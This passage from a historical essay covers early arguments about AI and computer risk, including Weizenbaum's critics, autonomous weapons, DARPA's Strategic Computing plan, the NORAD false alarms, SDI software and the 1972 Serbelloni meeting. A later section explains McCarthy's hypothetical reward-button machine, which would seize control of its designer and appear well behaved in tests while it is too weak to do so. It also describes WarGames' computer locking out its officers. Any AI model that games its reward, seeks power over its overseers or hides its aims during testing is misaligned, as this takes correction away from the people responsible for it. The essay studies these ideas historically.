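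His argument was weaker when he relied on disgust. In a passage that Rosenberg quotes, he called it "obscene" even to contemplate some applications, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. Rosenberg noted that machine vision might help people with poor sight at home and at work, and thought that artificial aids should be uncontroversial. Research on an aid connected to the brain might well begin with animals, so a ban based on disgust could prevent the development of an aid that most people would want.

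### McCarthy's and Michie's replies

John McCarthy, who had helped to name artificial intelligence, wrote a hostile review of the book, and Weizenbaum answered it point by point. McCarthy traced the book's positions to "new left" politics, a charge Weizenbaum called irrelevant. McCarthy also warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book, which Weizenbaum called indecent. When McCarthy took the book to say that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on computers' intelligence.

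McCarthy's best objection was about therapy. If a computer cured people, he could not see what was wrong with letting it treat them. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, while also doing harm. But lobotomy visibly damages the patient, so McCarthy could reject it by requiring that a cure do no serious harm. Weizenbaum's claim that therapy by computer would damage human culture is harder to answer, because that damage might not appear in any single patient. It is also harder to prove. Neither man accepted the other's standard of evidence. McCarthy asked for a source of knowledge besides science, and Weizenbaum asked how anyone could understand human beings without moral thinking.

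McCarthy also found menacing Weizenbaum's statement that people who know who they are need not ask what they should do. He thought a priesthood would have to apply such a rule to particular cases. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that people don't need experts to make moral decisions for them. His answer does not settle who decides when people disagree. If one hospital wants a computer therapist and another does not, somebody has to choose between banning computer therapists and letting each hospital decide, and Weizenbaum's principle gives them little help.

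Some other readers judged the argument separately from its tone. Buchanan thought that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from being challenged to sharpen their moral criteria. A researcher at MIT who liked McCarthy's review wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976) that shrill accusations obscured some important concerns. McCarthy stood by his review in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), saying he had already dealt with Weizenbaum's views at more than sufficient length and offering copies of the review.

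Donald Michie answered Weizenbaum in a British television debate in 1984. Tebbutt thought Michie looked smug and Weizenbaum defeated, but saw practical value in Michie's proposal that computer systems explain their reasoning, which would give people something to dispute. Weizenbaum had praised Dendral and Mathlab for much the same reason, so the two men were closer on this point than they appeared in the debate.

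An explanation helps only if somebody has time to read it, and a nuclear warning might leave only minutes. An explanation can also make people too trusting. Rosenberg worried that expert systems would make uncertain judgements look certain, and that officials would use them to defend their decisions, as they already used ordinary computers. But he accepted that such systems could save lives in emergencies when no specialist was available. Michie's proposal addresses the complaint that nobody understands the program, but it does not settle whether a computer should make the decision.

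### Giving up control to keep up with rivals

Weizenbaum wanted people to refuse to give computers certain decisions. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints a 1966 passage in which C. M. Cade had argued that governments could not realistically refuse. Cade thought that building a machine with superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that any country that had paid for one would use it for its most important decisions. He argued that the machine's advice would suffer if the government limited its information, but that without such limits the machine would in effect be running the country.

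Cade added that a country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others. Every major nation would therefore have to choose between handing control to "mechanical ministers" and submitting to a nation that had already done so. The process would end with one authority ruling the whole Earth. In this argument, governments give up control because they fear each other, not because any machine rebels or wants power.

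D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in the same year, also involves a race between rival states. The United States and the Soviet Union both develop superintelligent computers, and one computer improves itself until it can take over the planet. *AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the two works as making the same argument, but Jones's machine takes control by becoming more intelligent, as in Good's intelligence explosion, while Cade's machines need only govern better than ministers. The danger Cade describes could therefore arise earlier and without any self-improvement.

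Cade's argument is weakest where it moves from giving machines information to giving them control. A government can show a machine everything it knows and still make the final decision itself. One could reply that a minister who overrules a machine with better judgment will usually be wrong, and will eventually stop overruling it. But this would take time, and a government could still reserve certain decisions, such as going to war, for people.

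Cade also assumed that the advantage would be large and quick. If two countries started with equal economies, and the one that obeyed its machine grew by 1 per cent a year relative to the other, it would take about 70 years to become twice as large, which would leave its rival plenty of time to respond. With an advantage of 10 per cent a year, it would take about seven years. A smaller country with nuclear weapons can also deter a larger and cleverer one. And a country might be worse off for obeying its machine if the machine had the wrong goal, as in Wiener's example of the war game.

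He expected that if the West did not build such a machine, countries "more accustomed to iron dictatorships" would. This seems doubtful, because a dictator has more personal power to lose than an elected minister. A dictator might want a machine to watch the population but would have good reason not to let it choose the government.

The remaining premise is that rivals cannot agree to hold back. They had done so at least once, in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, whereas they would find it very difficult to check how often a foreign cabinet overrules its computer.

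## Autonomous weapons and computers in nuclear warning

Cade imagined governments handing their decisions to machines out of fear of their rivals. Armed forces had a more immediate reason to do so, because faster weapons left people less time to decide. From the late 1960s, American officers, senators and computer scientists argued about how much control to give computers in war.

People could have feared that autonomous weapons and nuclear warning computers were too unreliable to trust, because a computer might report an attack that was not happening. They could also have feared that the machines were too capable to control, because a computer might choose and carry out its actions too well or too fast for anyone to stop it. The two dangers need different remedies, because a more intelligent machine might be more reliable but would probably be harder to control. American officials mostly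 addressed reliability.

### The automated battlefield

General William Westmoreland commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968 and then became the army's chief of staff. In October 1969 he gave a speech about the army he expected to emerge from the war. In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he said that his troops had gone to Vietnam with abundant firepower and mobility but had struggled to find the enemy. He said they were "not quite a giant without eyes", but that the comparison had some validity.

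An army normally has to pin an enemy down before destroying it, which takes a lot of soldiers. Westmoreland argued in a speech that a commander who always knew where the enemy was, and could fire at once, would need far fewer. Sensors would find the enemy, computers would help evaluate the reports, and automated fire control would direct the shells. He thought the army was no more than ten years away from this battlefield, and was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". The Texas Observer (1969) was publicly quoting the speech by early November.

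Westmoreland said the system would help the commander make "sound and timely decisions" and that the army would still need skilled soldiers. He did not propose to put a computer in command. But an officer's approval may not mean much if the machine has already found the target and aimed the gun, and the officer has only a few seconds to object. The plan also required sensors that could distinguish an enemy from anyone else.

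The sensors already in Vietnam could not do this. *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, explains how they worked. A sensor in the ground detected moving people or vehicles and sent a radio signal to a readout device. Other equipment counted the signals and helped operators work out their speed and direction of travel. Troops used the sensors mainly in areas where they treated any movement as evidence of unfriendly activity. A refugee who entered one of these areas would have set off a sensor just as a soldier did, so whoever chose the areas had in effect decided who counted as an enemy.

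In August 1970 Senator William Proxmire asked the auditors to investigate the programme, and a Senate subcommittee on the electronic battlefield held hearings on 18, 19 and 24 November. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971) records the hearings.

The GAO auditors put the cost of the sensors and related munitions at $1.4 billion for the financial years 1967 to 1970, plus $219.7 million for 1971. Proxmire had cited a total of $3.25 billion, but the auditors did not count the army's new tactical computers or its night-vision devices. Officers said the sensors were effective. The auditors thought the sensors had probably saved some American lives, but found no feasible way to judge their effectiveness objectively. They also found no sign that sensors would reduce the total number of people the armed forces needed, the main benefit Westmoreland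 had promised.

These findings deal with whether the equipment worked and was worth the money. The auditors also considered whether American police might use it, and thought its bulk and cost would limit this. They had little reason to ask whether the sensors might escape human control, because the equipment showed a commander where something was moving and people decided what to do next.

### Weapons that already chose their targets

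Some weapons chose their own targets, within limits that people had set. Homing torpedoes in the Second World War steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. By 1980 the American navy had the Captor, a moored mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. It also had Phalanx, a ship's gun with its own radar. Once the crew switched it to automatic, Phalanx could detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without a further order.

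These are autonomous weapons by the usual definition, though none was intelligent in any interesting sense. People controlled them by deciding where to put them and when to switch them on. A Captor mine could not leave its mooring to hunt submarines elsewhere, and Phalanx could only hit things that came close to the ship. Such a weapon is dangerous if it is unreliable and mistakes a friendly submarine or aircraft for a hostile one, but the limits on where and when it works make it fairly easy to control.

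The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted machines that depended less on such limits. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for a new generation of military computers, listed some "smart" munitions and cruise missiles among existing autonomous systems. It also described future "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could travel long distances on reconnaissance and attack missions.

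### DARPA's plan

DARPA justified the plan with a story from a recent conflict. One side had a radar that was supposed to track aircraft through every manoeuvre. The other side had the same type of radar and worked out how to fool it by sending aircraft in groups of four that then split up in four directions. The radar pointed at the middle of the group, jittered and lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but nobody in the field could reprogram the radar, so engineers had to write new software at home and fly it out, which took several days.

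DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt to the unexpected. It proposed to develop them through three applications, each for one of the services. All three would use expert systems with thousands of rules.

| Application | What it would do | Computing that DARPA thought it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (army) | Plan a route, drive up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, identify objects and report back | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, and 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision |
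| Pilot's associate (air force) | Take over routine tasks, detect early signs of a malfunction and advise on tactics | Several thousand rules just to monitor the basic flight systems, applied perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible |
| Battle management system (navy) | Estimate the enemy's intentions, propose plans, predict their results and explain its reasoning | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

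The vehicle's expert system would have to run at least 70 times faster than existing ones, which had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. Its vision system needed a computer at least 250 times as fast as the most powerful conventional ones. All this equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt of power.

DARPA expected the programme to cost about $600 million in its first five years. It planned to spend $295 million of this from 1984 to 1986, including $48 million, or 16 per cent, on the military applications. Most of the rest was for general research, computer chips and laboratory equipment. The cost summary does not divide the $48 million among the three projects.

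This small share fits what later historians have found. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that planners chose the applications partly because they would intrigue the armed services. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) adds that DARPA's managers included them to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. So the plan is weak evidence that anybody was about to field a robot army. Neither the vehicle nor the pilot's associate reached its original goal.

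In the plan, officials treated unreliability as a lack of intelligence that better computers would fix. They came closest to the problem of control when they reported that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire might change quickly. A vehicle with orders to attack anything that crosses a river would be dangerous if a ceasefire began an hour after it left. But the officials took this concern, too, as a reason to build more adaptable machines.

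### The computer professionals' answer

The best-known criticism of the plan came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. According to Finn and DuPont, the group grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career working on an American air-defence system. Members disagreed about whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Smith, the group's first president, preferred technical arguments because computer scientists could make them with authority.

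Ornstein, Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman wrote an assessment of DARPA's plan, which Computers and People reprinted in 1985. They objected to relying on automatic decisions in critical military situations, but not to AI research or to military projects as such. They also thought DARPA's reasoning was circular. In that reasoning, fast battles push armies to rely on computers, but computers cannot cope with surprises, so armies have to rely on people. People cannot cope with the speed and complexity, so armies need more powerful computers.

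They argued that people deal with surprises by using common sense, which draws on a huge store of experience in ways nobody can predict. If you give a friend directions to your house, you do not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. You could not list everything that might happen, but your friend will manage without the list. A programmer who tries to write common sense down as rules faces the same endless list, and cannot rely on the machine to handle whatever the rules leave out. They added that the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child.

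DARPA could have replied that people make mistakes too. A pilot overloaded with information might be safer with a machine's help, even if the machine is sometimes wrong. The three critics partly accepted this, because they thought there might be no way to make reliable decisions in such circumstances "with computers or with humans". But if neither is reliable, it makes sense to use whichever makes fewer serious mistakes, and that might be the computer. Their argument is much stronger when a single mistake would be a catastrophe that nobody could correct. In an earlier version, which Finn and DuPont quote, they limited it to decisions "of potentially devastating consequence".

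Their supporting argument from AI's unfulfilled promises has held up less well. They pointed out that AI researchers in the 1950s had expected fully automatic translation, which still did not exist in 1985 but is now routine. Improvements in machines weaken criticism based on what they cannot do, but give more cause for worry to people who fear that machines will be too capable to control. Because the group had built its case on unreliability, it had little to say about a military computer that worked extremely well.

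Finn and DuPont report that the plan had broad support among computer scientists, including some at the Xerox laboratory, who saw a chance to change research in their field for generations.

### Law and arms control

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Other articles require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a state that wanted a robot to attack people would have to ask whether the robot could make that distinction.

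In 1987 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a commentary on the protocol. Its remarks on Article 36 mention remotely controlled weapons and weapons connected to sensors in the field. They conclude that these weapons were automating the battlefield and leaving the soldier a smaller and smaller part, which closely matches Westmoreland's description. The commentary adds that technology will destroy people if they let it master them.

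This is one of the few official texts of the period that raised the fear of losing control as well as of error. But its remark about mastery is a passing warning about technology in general and does not explain how control would be lost. The legal rule is more precise but rather weak, because each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result, and the United States signed the protocol without ratifying it. A weapon could also pass the review and still be dangerous in the way Cade or Good had in mind. For example, a machine that perfectly distinguished soldiers from civilians would satisfy the rule but might be harder to stop than one that did not.

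In the same year, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the physicist Allan Din. The book covered both AI in weapons and the use of advanced computing to support arms control. A program that sorts satellite photographs, for example, can help a country check that its rival is keeping a treaty. Limits on autonomous weapons are much harder to verify this way. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from a vehicle's appearance which program it runs, and its owner can install a forbidden one after they leave.

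### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Computers were already helping people decide whether a nuclear war had begun. The American warning system collected signals from satellites and radars, processed them at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command in Colorado, and sent the results to other command posts. *Computers and People* explains that the system's designers preferred too many alarms to too few, and lists past triggers including a rising moon and a flock of geese.

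On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Simulated data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman blame an operator who mounted the training tape on the wrong drive. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's flying command post, without the president aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found they had detected no missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

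On 3 June 1980 the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching and, seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The number kept changing, screens at other command posts showed different figures, and the satellites and radars again detected no missiles. Officers recognised the alarm as false within a few minutes. The same fault caused another alarm on 6 June.

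The cause was a computer chip worth less than a dollar. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each had the same form as a real warning but gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The equipment did not check whether the outgoing message matched the one that went in.

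In both cases people caught the error because they had another source of information and a few minutes to check it. In 1979 the officers could check with the radar stations, and in 1980 they could compare one command post's screen with another's. Common sense is less useful to a person whose information has all come through the same faulty computer. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman accepted that "so far" people had always had enough time to intervene.

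Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on these failures to the Armed Services Committee in October 1980. The air force built a separate testing centre so that exercises would not have to run on the live computers, and engineers added checks to the messages. These were good remedies for unreliable equipment, and nobody thought that the warning computers had goals of their own or were too intelligent to switch off.

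### Launching before the warheads land

The consequences of a false alarm depended on how the president responded. A missile launched from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten minutes. The 1979 alarm would have used up a fifth of the warning time for the first and more than half for the second.

By the late 1970s many American strategists feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Launch on warning was the cheapest solution. If the Soviet Union expected the silos to be empty when its warheads arrived, it would gain nothing by attacking them. In an article from the winter of 1979–80, the physicist Richard Garwin argued that launching under attack could make up for the silos' vulnerability. American officials did not promise either to use the option or to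 give it up.

Opponents of launching on warning argued that the United States could not recover from acting on a false alarm. It could wait to be sure an attack was real, because it would still have missiles on submarines even if its silos were destroyed. Supporters could answer that a false alarm would lead to war only if several independent systems and several people all made the same mistake.

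A small calculation shows why both sides could sound reasonable. Suppose that a serious false alarm happens once every two years and that people fail to catch one in a hundred. There would be 20 alarms in 40 years, and the chance of missing at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

That is an 18 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear war. If people miss only one alarm in a thousand, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Nobody knew which figure was closer to the truth, because people had caught all three or four alarms so far, and that record is consistent with both.

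This danger does not require an intelligent computer, or even one that makes decisions. The president would still give the order, but he would have only a few minutes and would get most of his information from the warning system, so his decision could not be much better than that information. Wiener's war-game machine, which would itself decide when to launch, is the extreme case of this dependence on computers.

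### Whether anyone could trust the software

A defence against missiles would leave even less time. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as "Star Wars", a plan to protect the United States by shooting down missiles. Later that year DARPA wrote that such a defence would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. In the same paragraph, DARPA admitted that the factors affecting the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

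Computers and People reprints part of a newspaper report on a Senate hearing in April 1984. Officials at the hearing acknowledged that lasers in space would have to hit Soviet missiles soon after launch, before they released their warheads, and that this might leave the White House no time to decide. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, and asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said that he had not.

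Senator Joseph Biden then asked what would happen if the president made a mistake and provoked the Soviet Union into a real attack. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, replied that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden said this convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme. Tsongas had objected to people losing the decision, and Biden to the damage an error could do. Cooper addressed only the concern about error, and the technology he suggested would have taken even more of the decision away from the president.

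David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, made the most detailed case against the software. He did not oppose military work or share all the views of Ornstein's group. In 1985 he resigned from the panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing. Finn and DuPont quote his resignation letter, in which he wrote that the system's goals "cannot be attained" and that he could see "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meetings.

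Parnas explained why in a series of short papers. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under the loads in between, because a small change in load has a small effect on the bridge. But one wrong character in a program can make it fail completely in a case that differs only slightly from a thousand it has handled correctly. Programmers therefore make large programs dependable by letting people use them for years and correcting the errors that turn up.

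A missile defence could not go through this process. Its programmers would have to describe Soviet warheads and decoys that they had never seen and that the Soviet Union could change. They could not test the whole system under realistic conditions without a nuclear war, and the battle would be over before they could find and correct the first mistake. Parnas did not think AI would help, since programs based on rules of thumb are even harder to predict. A mathematical proof could show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right.

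He accepted that programmers might happen to write software that worked the first time, but said nobody would have good reason to believe they had. The defence was meant to let people stop relying on the threat of retaliation, so a system they could not trust would fail at its main task even if it had no errors.

The Eastport group, a panel of computer scientists advising the same programme, replied in December 1985. It accepted that the contractors' proposed designs relied too heavily on one enormous, tightly connected program. But it argued that engineers could build the system out of many battle stations that worked largely on their own. They could test one station or a small group and infer how the whole system would perform. If one station failed, the others would keep working.

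Suppose the Soviet Union launches 10,000 warheads at a defence with three layers, each of which stops 90 per cent of what reaches it. If the layers fail independently, the number that get through is:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

But if all three layers run software with the same hidden error, and a new kind of decoy triggers it, they might all fail at once and let all 10,000 through. So the Eastport group's answer depends on the stations failing independently. It works well for faults such as a broken chip, which happen in one place at a time, but less well for mistakes in the programmers' understanding of the enemy, which they would probably build into every station.

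Supporters also replied that a defence could be useful without being perfect. If it might stop half the warheads, a Soviet planner could no longer count on destroying any particular target. Parnas's argument is much weaker against this modest goal, but Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and a defence that let 5,000 warheads through would not do that.

The dispute reached a wide public. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jon Jacky recalls a 1985 debate on it at MIT between four prominent computer scientists, which *The New York Times* and others reported. Joseph Weizenbaum took part on Parnas's side. Jacky had already explained the software problem in *The Atlantic* that June, and he believes his article was the first on the subject in a popular magazine. The United States never built the space-based defence, but its cost, the limits of lasers and the end of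 the Cold War would have been sufficient reasons without the software problem.

### *WarGames* and the directive on computer security

The film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, combines several of these dangers. It begins with a drill in which some officers refuse to launch their missiles, so the air force replaces them with a computer. A teenager looking for new video games breaks into that computer by telephone and starts a simulated nuclear war. The officers at NORAD mistake the simulation for a Soviet attack, much as real officers there did in 1979. The computer keeps playing to win, locks the officers out and tries to find the codes that would let it launch real missiles.

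The film has both an unreliable warning display and a machine that people cannot stop. Like Wiener's war-game machine, the machine pursues the goal of its game without distinguishing the game from the world. The officers cannot unplug it because the missile systems would register its shutdown as destruction by an attack. The off switch fails because somebody designed the system to survive the loss of its headquarters, which does not require the machine to be clever. The machine stops when it learns from playing thousands of games that nobody can win.

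Reagan saw the film that month. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. About a week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later, in September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

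The directive was a rare case of a story about a dangerous computer leading to official policy. It was meant to stop outsiders from breaking into government systems, as the teenager did, or listening in on them. It gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. It did not consider whether a computer should control missiles, or what people should do if one locked them out. In 1987 Congress took away some of the agency's new responsibilities, largely because civil-liberties groups and businesses did not want an intelligence agency overseeing civilian computers.

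## What AI researchers themselves judged in 1972 and 1973

Some artificial intelligence researchers met from 11 to 15 June 1972 to discuss the dangers of their own work. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University convened the meeting. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, funded it and hosted it at its conference centre, Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

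Michie corresponded with the foundation for almost two years. In April 1971 he promised "some very startling social repercussions" and listed threats to jobs, to people's pride in their intellect and to military security. His title for the meeting then referred to the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher. By June 1972 it had become *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and the agenda covered benefits as well as threats. Powell, who found the records of the meeting in several archives, thinks the new title shifted attention from what researchers ought to do to what might happen.

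Five of the ten participants worked at universities: Michie, Cordell Green and John McCarthy of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse. Four worked for companies: Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will for IBM, and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he wrote to Michie that spring on Stanford's letterhead.)

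William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended, and Michie insisted she was a full member of the conference. Olson classed her with the other participants' wives as a "non-conferee", and Green's outline of the discussions does not mention her.

Michie took many of his themes from a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found Michie's department. Gregory had since moved to Bristol and did not attend the meeting. His paper argued that inventions often do harm in ways nobody notices at first. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, which made people ill. Gregory also argued that people could not decide whether to have a machine judge by measuring its results, because the question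 was moral. His bus example suggests that researchers should keep watching for harm as a technology spreads, since a list drawn up at one meeting will probably miss the most important effects.

### What the group feared

Green's outline lists these dangers:

- People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines.
- They might lose control of systems too complex for them to understand.
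- Autonomous networks that run cities might disregard human values.
- Computers might help "political megalomaniacs".
- Democracies might become tyrannies by getting better at watching, persuading and coercing people.
- Countries might compete ruthlessly in machine intelligence.

In *Nature* the following February, Michie explained how the loss of control could happen. Engineers would in any case use conventional technology to link the computers that ran a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. Later they would probably add planning and decision-making abilities that other researchers had developed for robots in space and under the sea. City dwellers might then depend on a system that nobody fully understood or controlled.

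The danger in Michie's account is close to the one Weizenbaum described, in which people depend on programs they cannot explain. It involves no machine that seeks power, and no machine has to be as intelligent as a person. The doubtful step is linking the computers, since a city could run its sewage and its banks on separate ones so that a failure in one could not spread to the other. Michie did not suggest this.

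As countermeasures, he suggested procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. An auditing program might be hard to understand, but it could still help, because checking one property of a system is often easier than building the system. To guard against megalomaniacs, the group suggested that the state might monitor and control access to large databases. This would work against a private plotter but not against a megalomaniac who ran the state, and it might make the tyranny on Green's list easier to achieve.

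The group also listed benefits, including computer aids for artists and composers and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science. Michie hoped that intelligent factories could make one-off goods again, as craftsmen had. The participants could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies".

At the end they signed a joint conclusion that computing and automation were already having increasingly important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time before it would be "developed to any significant degree". The conclusion did not commit anyone to further work.

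### Michie's attempts to reconvene the group

Michie still wanted to continue. In *Nature* he described the meeting as an early stage of a study that would take several years, and in 1973 he asked for £4,000 to spend two years on it. He planned to consult the same group, along with new witnesses on education and politics, subjects he admitted the meeting had treated superficially. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others.

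He then tried to hold a second conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find enough money and participants. He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, who was in the British cabinet for most of that period. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad. He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh covering the social aspects of AI.

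Excitement about human-level machines was also starting to fade. People who no longer expect such machines have little reason to travel to Greece to discuss them, so waiting could easily lead to dropping the subject.

### Lighthill and the threat to funding

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". She thinks researchers postponed action partly because their funding was threatened and partly because they trusted AI to solve the problems it caused.

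Michie faced a real threat from James Lighthill, who had begun reviewing AI for Britain's Science Research Council early in 1972. SIGART Newsletter (1973), a bulletin for AI researchers, reprinted articles about the review from *Science* and *The Times*. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and robot building, which he thought formed a poor bridge between the other two. He was cautiously optimistic about the first two but not about robots, and wondered whether the men who built them were making up for their inability to give birth.

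Researchers replied that robots were tools for studying intelligence and that Lighthill's categories were arbitrary. Eleven American scientists wrote to the council in support of the Edinburgh team, the only British university team that built robots. The council held back the report for over a year and did not renew Michie's main grant. By June 1973 the team was living "from hand to mouth" on money from continental Europe.

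Powell finds that Michie already knew when he set the final agenda that the Lighthill report would move money away from his work. This could well explain why he added benefits to an agenda that originally contained only threats. It explains less well why the group put off action, because most of the participants worked in the United States, where Lighthill had no authority. American researchers did worry that officials would use his report to cut their budgets, but the evidence for this comes from 1973. Michie, who had the most to lose, was also the one who kept asking for a longer study.

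Their faith in AI is a better explanation, at least for McCarthy. In 2016 the philosopher Margaret Boden wrote that McCarthy had refused to join the meeting because he thought it was too soon to speculate. Powell corrects this, since the foundation's papers list McCarthy as an expert speaker. But Powell also reports that McCarthy called it "too early to speculate", and her source is the same page of Boden's book. McCarthy's letter to Michie of 21 April 1972 is better evidence of his views.

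### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy listed eleven points he planned to make at the meeting. He thought that people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that nobody knew how long this would take. Doing so might require a stroke of genius like Newton's, and could take five years or five hundred.

He doubted that robots and people would ever be equal partners, as they are in science fiction. Once a machine was as intelligent as a man, he argued, it would become much more intelligent with "just the next generation computer". Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this does not require the machine to design anything, because human engineers build a faster computer and run the same program on it.

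How much more capable this would make the machine depends on how much extra speed helps with the task. A program that runs ten times as fast can finish ten days' work in one, but it may not produce better ideas. Suppose a chess program has to examine six times as many positions to look one move further ahead. A computer ten times as fast would let it look only about 1.3 moves further in the same time. In *Nature*, Michie called this kind of growth, the "combinatorial explosion", the natural enemy of the AI researcher. McCarthy's conclusion is more plausible for tasks such as checking calculations, where ten times the speed means ten times the output.

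McCarthy also thought it unlikely that machines would want freedom or power. Programmers would have to work hard to give machines motives as complicated as a person's, and it would be easier and better to have machines advise people on how to reach a goal within set limits. People could then understand the consequences of following the advice before they acted.

He saw an exception if someone built a self-improving system that nobody understood, rather than working out how intelligence operates and programming it. Such a machine might aim to get its designer to press a reward button. McCarthy warned that it might achieve this more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He thought the approach could be dangerous without precautions, though existing attempts were too primitive to do harm.

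This argument is more precise than most warnings of the time. The designer presses the button to show that he is pleased, but the machine's goal is the press itself. If good work leads to a press six times in ten and controlling the designer leads to one every time, a machine that seeks as many presses as possible will take control of him as soon as it can. While it is too weak to do that, good work is its best option, so it will look well behaved in tests.

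The example also weakens McCarthy's reassurance about motives. Nobody gave his machine a desire for power, but it seeks power over its designer because that helps get the button pressed. This fits Samuel's description of "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's own instructions. McCarthy could answer that he had recommended machines that only give advice, which is a sound answer as long as other people build that kind.

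McCarthy wrote that policy decisions about using human-level AI could wait "till we know more about it". He argued that once people understood intelligence well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the effects of each policy and could also ask the machine. Relying on the machine's answer has the same weakness as Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it. McCarthy therefore doubted that the conference would be useful and warned Michie that "we may just waste each other's time". That remark may be the source of the story that he stayed away.

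McCarthy judged the near future well. He expected AI based on the knowledge of 1972 to matter less to society than the home console and the information systems connected to it.

He repeated the case for waiting in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a May 1973 memorandum on the science behind military funding decisions. He wrote that people could keep AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. He considered AI less dangerous in human conflicts than nuclear or biological technology, and thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" might use it successfully. He argued that little could or should be done yet, because methods of control should rest on a better understanding of intelligence.

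Nobody gains from an uncontrollable machine, but someone might still risk building one. Companies risk reactor accidents because they want electricity and think an accident unlikely. A government that feared losing a war might likewise accept a one in twenty chance of losing control of a machine in exchange for a large advantage. The memorandum does not discuss this possibility or mention the reward button.

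### Whether 1972 was too early

If "too early" means that nobody could say when intelligent machines would arrive, it was true but a poor reason to wait. McCarthy thought they might come in five years or in five hundred, and with a range that wide, some preparation has to begin as if they will come in five.

A much better argument for waiting is that nobody knew what to prepare for. Engineers cannot design a safeguard for a machine without some idea of how it works. Powell points out that researchers later largely abandoned the symbolic methods of the 1970s, in which people wrote explicit rules, for neural networks, which the Serbelloni group had not considered. Detailed safeguards for the programs of 1972 would therefore mostly have been wasted.

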